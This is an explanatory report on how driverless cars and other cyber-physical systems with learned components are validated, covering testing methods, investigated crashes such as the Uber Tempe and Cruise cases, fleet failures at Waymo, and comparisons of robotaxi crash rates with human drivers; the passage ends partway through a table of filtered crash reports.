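# Validating Autonomous Systems with Learned Components: Methods, Evidence from Deployment, and Lessons for Software Agents

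## What does it mean to validate a physical system that contains a learned component?

Validation means gathering evidence that a system behaves acceptably in the conditions in which people will use it. For driverless cars, drones and aircraft systems, that evidence has to cover software and physics together. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems because their software senses and controls a physical process in a continuous loop, reading sensors and sending commands to brakes, motors or control surfaces. Engineers traditionally wrote all of this software by hand, but many newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images.

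### One car and one crossing

A driverless car approaches a crossing at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) while a pedestrian stands in its lane. Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw signals. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds, which driving software uses to choose a path and a speed. The car brakes, and the pedestrian may hurry on or freeze. A fraction of a second later, the sensors record a scene that the braking has changed, and the cycle repeats. This cycle, in which the car senses, decides and acts and the world responds, is called a closed loop.

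In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) write the driving software's response as $R = DP(W + E)$, where $DP$ is the driving policy, $W$ represents the true objects around the car, and $E$ is the perception error. The error affects what the car does only through $R$, so they count an error as critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour. For example, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is not critical if the car still stops.

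How much a missed pedestrian costs depends heavily on when the miss happens. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure perception errors by the braking they would demand. For an object that keeps a steady speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - v\,t)}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $d$ the distance and $t$ the reaction delay, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At the crossing, a detection at 25 metres calls for 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the detector misses the pedestrian for one second, 17 metres remain and the demand rises to 2.2. After two seconds it is 4.8. After two and a half seconds the car is 5 metres away and would need 12.3 m/s², more than the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking. The first second of blindness is nearly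 free, and the last half-second decides the outcome.

Standard detector scores leave all this out. They compare the detector's output with labelled recordings, in which no car responds to anything (an "open-loop" test). Kaul and colleagues point out that under such a score, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane counts as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Across two public driving datasets, they found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. The exact share depends on the thresholds they chose, and they offer the method for ranking errors but don't claim it can replace a closed-loop test. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) examines the opposite mismatch, in which errors leave the perception score close to perfect but still lead the car to break a driving rule, for instance by colliding.

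Piazzoni and colleagues tested this in simulation. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on recorded street scenes and fitted a statistical model of its errors for three sensor setups: camera only, lidar only, and camera, lidar and radar together. They then fed those errors into a simulator in which Apollo drove towards a jaywalking pedestrian, 500 times per setup. The camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but the car came within one metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of its runs and in none of the runs with the other setups. The camera model put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the driving software did not predict a collision. The same kind of errors was less dangerous when the researchers added a slower vehicle ahead. The camera figure fell to 59.0%, because the car was already driving more slowly behind that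 vehicle.

These figures come from one driving program in one simulator, so they don't establish how well cameras work in general. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a proper check of error models fitted to real data would require physical tests. But the detection rate, which a component test would normally report, did not indicate any problem.

### Verification, validation and the trouble with learned parts

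Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In verification, they check whether a product meets its written requirements. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes this as proof that the product can meet each "shall" statement. In validation, they check whether the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. For example, an engineer can quickly verify the requirement "the detector shall find 99% of the pedestrians in this set of recordings". Validation is still needed to determine whether a car with that detector treats people acceptably at an unlit crossing in the rain, since the requirement may have been the wrong one even if the detector meets it perfectly. This distinction is separate from the one between component and system, as NASA's process calls for validation at every layer, from the lowest component up to the complete system.

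A learned component makes both verification and validation harder. Verification needs a precise requirement and a way to check the product against it, but nobody wrote down the rule a network uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and nobody knows how to state that rule as a condition on pixel values.

Proof is sometimes possible where the requirement does have a mathematical form. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, studied a neural network that steers a car along a path. The car's state $x$ changes at a rate $f_p(x, u)$, where $u$ is the steering command. The sensors return $y = g(x)$, and the network computes $u = h(y)$. Substitution gives

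$$\dot{x} = f_p(x, h(g(x)))$$

so the network and the car become one equation of motion, and the researchers proved that a car obeying it never leaves a safe region around the path. The result is a real guarantee about the whole loop. It is also a guarantee about a small world: a simplified car at constant speed, a network of at most a thousand neurons, and two input numbers (the distance from the path and the angle to it). Networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs, according to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Testers therefore treat the system as a black box: they choose its inputs, watch its behaviour and make no attempt to reason about its insides.

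Validation is harder for a different reason: a learned component's errors come in clusters. The component tends to fail where its training data is thin. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, cites industrial models that perform well on historical data but degrade when sensors shift, equipment wears or operating modes change. Errors also cluster in ordinary driving. In Piazzoni and colleagues' data, detection rates vary with an object's distance and how much of it is hidden behind other things, and they warn that an average over visible and hidden objects may mislead.

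Errors can cluster in time as well. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be one in ten billion. If instead one miss follows another with a probability of 90%, the overall miss rate can still be 10%, but the chance of ten in a row is about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, but in Piazzoni and colleagues' error model the chance of a miss does depend on whether the detector missed the object a moment before. A tester who knows only the average miss rate cannot tell these two detectors apart, even though the second is far too dangerous to use on a road.

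### The formal picture

Corso and colleagues formulate the problem generally enough to cover cars, aircraft and planetary rovers. A system operates in an environment. Disturbances are the things the tester may vary in that environment, such as a pedestrian's steps, another driver's braking, glare or sensor noise. With the system and environment fixed, a sequence of disturbances $x$ determines a trajectory $s = f(x)$, which records the whole run. A specification $\psi$ divides trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A probability model $p(x)$ describes how likely each sequence of disturbances is in real use.

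- **Falsification** is the search for any failure: find an $x$ such that $f(x)$ breaks $\psi$.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** is the search for the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$.
- **Failure probability estimation** is the calculation of $P_{\text{fail}}$, the chance that an $x$ drawn from $p$ breaks $\psi$.

Falsification at the crossing might find a failure in which a pedestrian steps out, turns back twice and then sprints through a patch of glare. This exposes a flaw, though perhaps one that no passenger will ever encounter. The most likely failure may be more ordinary, such as a person in dark clothes walking out from between parked cars. A regulator can't learn from either result how often to expect a collision, and needs an estimate of the failure probability for that. Falsification can proceed without $p(x)$, but finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure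 probability both depend on it. This distribution comes from expert judgement or collected data, and if it poorly represents the place where the system operates, the resulting estimate can be precise but wrong for that place.

The formal picture shows why all three tasks are hard. "The car shall not hit a pedestrian" is a statement about the car and the pedestrian together, so testers must run both. A failure is a sequence of events, and even ten seconds at ten steps per second, with only two options at each step, allows about $10^{30}$ different sequences. Once a system is mature enough to deploy, almost all of its runs end well, so random trials would rarely find a failure. Researchers have therefore developed directed search algorithms and methods for estimating small probabilities.

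The tester must also decide where the system under test ends. If the simulator produces camera images, the learned detector is part of that system. If the simulator instead supplies a list of objects with errors already added, as Piazzoni and colleagues' did, the perception errors are treated as disturbances. This second approach takes far less computation and shows directly which errors the driving software can tolerate, but the results depend on how closely the error model matches the detector's real errors.

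These definitions can also apply to software agents. A tool-using agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Mirto and colleagues treat the agent's trajectory (the states it passes through, the actions it takes and a record of each step) as the thing to validate, because tool calls that each work in isolation can still do harm in the wrong order.

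### Where the claim applies, and who takes over

A failure probability always refers to some set of conditions. For a vehicle, those conditions are its operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in the standards), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which it is meant to work. A company might confine its cars to the mapped streets of one city and keep them parked when it snows. Narrowing the domain leaves fewer disturbances to test and makes the claimed failure probability easier to support, but it also makes the car less useful. The company then also has to validate that the car can detect when it is about to leave the domain.

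SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, a human driver is in charge and must watch the road. At Level 3, the software does all the driving within its operating domain, but a person must be ready to take over when the software signals. At Level 4, the software must also reach a safe state without human help when something goes wrong. At Level 5, the operating domain has no limits.

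Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so their fallback matters a great deal. A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally, for example after a sensor fails or when the car reaches the edge of its operating domain. Usually the car pulls over and stops. In an earlier edition of its taxonomy, SAE International (2016) noted that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that a system able to perform one may not be able to perform the other. Evidence that a car drives well therefore does not show that it will stop safely. For example, it might stop on a railway crossing instead of at the kerb.

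Operators can add remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers queries from the vehicle or suggests a path without driving it. The system then includes that person and a radio link. If the assistant misjudges a scene, or fifty cars need help at once, this affects how the service behaves in public. A validation that leaves out the assistant therefore doesn't cover the system the public encounters.

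### What the public can see

Public evidence about deployed systems comes from several sources. Companies publish studies of their own fleets. They have the mileage data these studies need, but they also choose the method. Crash reports to regulators cover many companies but contain little context. Recalls document a defect and its proposed repair. Official investigations reconstruct single events in detail but cannot show how often such events happen. Other researchers can repeat academic tests, but these mostly run open-source software such as Apollo in a simulator, rather than the systems that carry passengers.

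Robotaxis dominate this record, partly because of how regulators collect it. Since 2021, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. They must report a crash if automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash led to a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), a tow-away or a certain amount of property damage is also enough. A robotaxi crash that only damages property can therefore be reportable when the same crash in a Level 2 car would not be.

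Differences in data recording widen the gap. Automated driving systems tend to carry many sensors and keep detailed logs, so their operators can report crashes promptly and at length. There are millions of Level 2 cars, mostly privately owned, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA therefore warns against treating the reports as a representative sample of crashes.

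The reports have two further gaps that matter for validation. Companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports give crash counts without the exposure (the miles or encounters in which a crash could have happened) needed to calculate rates. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain at the time.

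## What has gone wrong in deployed autonomous systems?

Crash investigators can use an automated vehicle's logs, which record what its sensors detected, how its software interpreted that data and which commands it sent. From these logs, they can build a timeline detailed to fractions of a second and look for the point where a different design would have changed the outcome. In most well-documented cases, the sensors detected the hazard, but the software then failed in prediction, decision-making or recovery.

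### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that spot. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

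| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
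| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software relabelled an object, it discarded the object's tracking history, so it lost the evidence that the pedestrian had been moving steadily across the road. It then used a goal associated with the new label to predict the object's movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

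The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). By the braking formula that Kaul and colleagues use, with their 0.3-second delay, ordinary braking of about 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping required far harder braking than Uber allowed it to use.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, which was longer than the time left before impact. The software also delayed any emergency braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could step in, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software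 would brake as hard as the limit allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Since it couldn't, the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

This design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before. She had spent 34% of the drive looking there. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reasons to expect inattention, since between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

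Uber had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking, a possible backstop, to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so real results might have been worse.

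The missing test would have covered a common situation. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during test drives, and Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that walked into the road. Sending the same dummies, with a bicycle, in front of a car whose operator did nothing would have tested both the prediction and the braking pause. After the crash, Uber reran the scene in simulation with software from September 2018, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. This test was easy to pass, because Uber had repaired the software after the crash and already knew the scenario.

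Uber's earlier test drives had given little warning. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company had logged 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so a tester who looked only at this history would have worried about rear-end collisions.

### Water that the car detected and drove into

A map cannot set all the limits of a robotaxi's operating domain in advance. Heavy rain can make an ordinary lane unsafe for any car, so the vehicle has to recognise the change and act on it.

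On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The same day, Waymo restricted its service at times and places where flooding on faster roads was likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 driving systems in its driverless fleet. NHTSA warned in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that a car entering a flooded road could lose control.

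The car detected the water but didn't stop, so a test of perception alone would have passed it. Waymo left the cause field on the recall form blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the software judged the water shallow enough or had no firm rule to stop for it. The form limits the defect to higher-speed roads, which suggests that a trial on a slow street might have missed it. A useful test would vary the water depth and the speed limit together, and would check whether the car stops as well as whether it detects the water.

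Waymo first narrowed the operating domain through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, and in May 2026 it was still developing a final remedy. The same pattern of a correct first reaction followed by a wrong second one appears in Waymo's school-bus recall. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then passed it.

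### A car that pulled over with a person underneath

A response meant to make a situation safe can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from the two firms' reports.

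The woman stepped onto the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car touched her. The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane were pulling away from a green light on the other side of the junction. The Cruise software predicted that she would clear its lane in time, and the car kept accelerating. She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for that possibility because it did not check for collisions between other road users.

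The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's camera. The Cruise car's software stopped tracking her reliably about a second later. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was 6.5 metres away. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would have avoided any contact. The car sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

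The car then failed in a separate way. Its left front wheel went over her, and it stopped with her beneath it 1.8 seconds after the impact. The collision detector had registered a side impact, so the software began to pull the car over, and it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because the software detected wheel slip, which occurred because her body was obstructing a wheel. Otherwise, it might have driven on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had live video within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started moving again without waiting for them.

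Several errors had to coincide for the Cruise robotaxi to drag the pedestrian. Exponent found that the car had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent found no broken hardware or software malfunction. Koopman calls this kind of problem a "functional insufficiency", in which every part works as built but the design is inadequate for the situation.

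Accounts differ on how much of the accident anyone should have foreseen. Quinn Emanuel stressed that it would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, and Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman replies that robotaxis will regularly meet emergencies that other people cause, and that some human drivers would have braked on seeing the woman stranded in the next lane. The defence is somewhat persuasive for the first impact but much less so for the dragging, because Exponent itself accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

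A simulation that ends at the first collision can't find this failure. Testers would have to start runs just after a collision, with a person against or under the car, and give the software an incorrect impact report or map position. The specification is simply that the car must not move until someone has established where the person is.

Cruise's conduct after the crash made the case harder to learn from. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave, as Cruise later acknowledged, was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

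### One queue for a whole fleet

A cautious response that is harmless in one car can be disruptive when several hundred cars do the same thing. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a request to a remote assistant and wait for confirmation that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

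Waymo described the sequence in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

A sudden change after hours of normal running is typical of a queue once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one faces a 15-minute wait. Waiting cars also block the street for other traffic, including other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet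 and Society, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for an operator whose systems treat each car as independent.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for emergency services. Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a stopped Waymo car delayed it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. Most reports of stuck cars came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending a service doesn't clear the cars already on the street.

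The size of the failure depends on what one counts. Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. It said that over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had nothing to do with dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The city identified 42 incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday, and considers its figure far too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars, and at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. At a public hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, the number an outsider would most need to judge whether it could happen again.

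No test of a single car could have revealed this problem, but a load test could have, by simulating several hundred cars in a blackout, sending their requests to the number of staff actually on duty and measuring the waiting times. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency in the city without getting an effective response. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet had grown since then, but Waymo had not adjusted the policy to match. The company now has an automatic alert for surges in requests and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

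### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. People disagree about whether this was a failure.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the fourth. The Waymo car, approaching at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. Unlike the Cruise car, it stayed where it was. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

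Waymo defended the car's reaction, saying it had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, as Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reported. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the energy at impact that it would have had at 14 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed.

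In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car approached with appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this question, because it takes the approach speed as given and covers only who would have braked better from that speed.

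A small calculation shows how much depends on that speed. Steady braking over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount of squared speed. If the car went from 17 to 6 mph before reaching the girl, then braking equally hard from the same point would have brought it to a complete stop from any speed below

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}.$$

A car that reacted in the same way but was driving slightly more slowly, at 15 mph, would have stopped before reaching her. This is only a rough estimate, because the published speeds are rounded and the braking may not have been steady.

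The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A commentary, Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. That is possible but unproven, because the car had just turned into the street and an accelerating car can easily gain 2 mph in a second. Even a legal speed may not have been a careful one, since a queue of cars outside a school in the morning is a sign that children may be about to get out. A tester could simulate hidden children beside such a queue at several approach speeds, but someone would first have to decide what approach speed is acceptable.

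The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026, before it had determined a probable cause.

### Counting faults by the hundred

Researchers have also studied large numbers of bugs from open-source projects. Garcia and colleagues (2020) examined code changes in two driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and manually classified 499 bugs into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). The survey also describes a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, open-source software that automates part of the driving in ordinary cars. About 31% concerned the interface to particular car models and 26% concerned planning and control. Many of these bugs were therefore conventional engineering faults that involved no learned component.

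These counts describe software that is now several years old. A larger, later study, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), covers 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware. Fixes to how data moves through the software appeared 364 times, across many different symptoms. Fixes to how the software tracks its own state were most frequent for stopping and parking symptoms and for obstacle-processing symptoms. The Tempe car's discarded tracking history was a problem in obstacle processing, and the Cruise car's mistaken pullover was a problem in stopping and parking, though neither was a coding mistake.

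Timperley and colleagues collected 221 bugs from seven robot systems built on ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. According to the summary of their finding in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file. This further supports testing whole systems.

Bug studies, however, include only the bugs that developers noticed and repaired, and they give a faulty display the same weight as a faulty brake command. They also leave out designs that work as intended but are still unsafe. Uber's engineers had deliberately chosen the one-second pause, and Exponent found no malfunction in the Cruise car, so a bug count might have missed the central problem in both cases.

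### What investigated cases cannot show

The failures are different enough that no single test would expose them all.

| Mechanism | Case | Where the sequence broke | Test that would exercise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction tied to an unstable label | Tempe, 2018 | Each new label erased the pedestrian's history | Dummy with a bicycle crossing mid-block |
| Reliance on a human supervisor | Tempe, 2018 | Operator looked away for five seconds | Takeover times during long, uneventful shifts |
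| Detection without a sufficient response | Flooded lane, 2026 | Car slowed but drove on | Varied water depths and speed limits |
| Fallback based on a wrong diagnosis | Cruise, 2023 | Car pulled over with a person underneath | Runs that begin just after a collision |
| Shared dependence on remote staff | San Francisco, 2025 | Requests arrived faster than staff could answer | Fleet-wide load test with actual staffing |
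| Approach speed (disputed) | Santa Monica, 2026 | Speed may have left too little margin | Hidden children beside a school queue |

The tests in the last column are much easier to identify after the failures than before. A tester in 2017 would have had to pick the woman with the bicycle out of an enormous number of equally plausible scenes. Blaming a company for a missing test is fairer when it had a specific warning, as Uber did with jaywalkers and inattentive operators and Waymo did with its hotline.

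These cases also reached investigators because somebody was harmed or the public noticed. The software in Tempe may have relabelled other pedestrians on other nights with no consequence, because none of them stepped into the car's lane, and nobody outside the company would know. The Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), counted 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County by early October 2026. More than 80% caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo car was standing still. Very few such crashes will ever get a second-by-second timeline, so the causes of everyday collisions remain much less well understood than those of the famous ones.

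Successes are also underreported. Waymo published its figure of 7,000 dark traffic signals handled only because the blackout had embarrassed it, and there is no public record of the times a robotaxi braked soon enough to avoid hitting a child. An investigation can prove that a failure mechanism exists and show how to test for it, but not how often the failure occurs or whether human drivers on the same streets would have done worse.

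## How often do driverless cars crash, compared with human drivers?

On current evidence, Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets. Researchers outside the company estimate that Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police is 68% lower. Waymo estimates that its rate of crashes in which someone was hurt is 82% lower. Both percentages depend on which crashes the researchers counted and which human drivers they chose for comparison.

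### How a fair comparison works

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, but robotaxi companies and human drivers report very different crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a federal crash report about a robotaxi that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Hardly any driver would tell the police about that. Even among crashes that injure someone, about a third go unreported, by one US estimate. NHTSA narrowed the gap in June 2025 by setting a minimum amount of property damage for company reports, but companies still have more to lose than private drivers if they leave a crash out.

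Raw totals therefore mislead, because they include many minor collisions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 crashes that Waymo reported in six months. Waymo estimates that in about 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

To compare driverless cars with human drivers, researchers pick a crash severity that both sets of records capture, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. They then restrict the human data to the same cities, types of road and types of vehicle. They also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company's record counts its own vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles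 per million miles. Using 1.9 as the human rate would make a robotaxi exactly as safe as the average car appear to crash about 1.8 times as often.

Waymo's analysts make two further adjustments. Crash rates vary within a city, so they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also scale up the number of human injury crashes to allow for the unreported ones. In simplified form, the human benchmark is

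$$r_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the police-reported crash rate in area $i$, $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, and $u$ is the fraction of crashes that nobody reports. Waymo sets $u$ at 0.32 for injury crashes, which raises the benchmark by 47%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

### What Waymo reports

Waymo's own researchers published the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from its reports to NHTSA, built the human benchmarks from state police and mileage records, and sorted the crashes into eleven types.

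Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury, serious injury and airbag deployment than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less common. No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers, although for the rarer types there may have been too little data to detect a modest increase.

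Waymo's online dashboard extends the same kind of comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 1,020 expected at human rates.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
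| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. The dashboard shows 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, roughly three compared with the 58 expected at human rates. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles to support one.

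Peer reviewers have examined the method and the results for the first 56.7 million miles, but not the dashboard's current figures. Nearly four-fifths of the dashboard's miles were driven later. Waymo publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmark data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation, though they cannot independently verify the mileage.

### The independent study

Teoh and his colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road-safety research organisation. They did their own analysis, choosing which crashes to include and which human benchmark to use, but their data was only partly independent because they had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Their paper is a preprint that they have submitted to a journal.

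They began with every federal report on a Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024, and filtered the reports in stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
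| Waymo crashes without a human driver | 64 |

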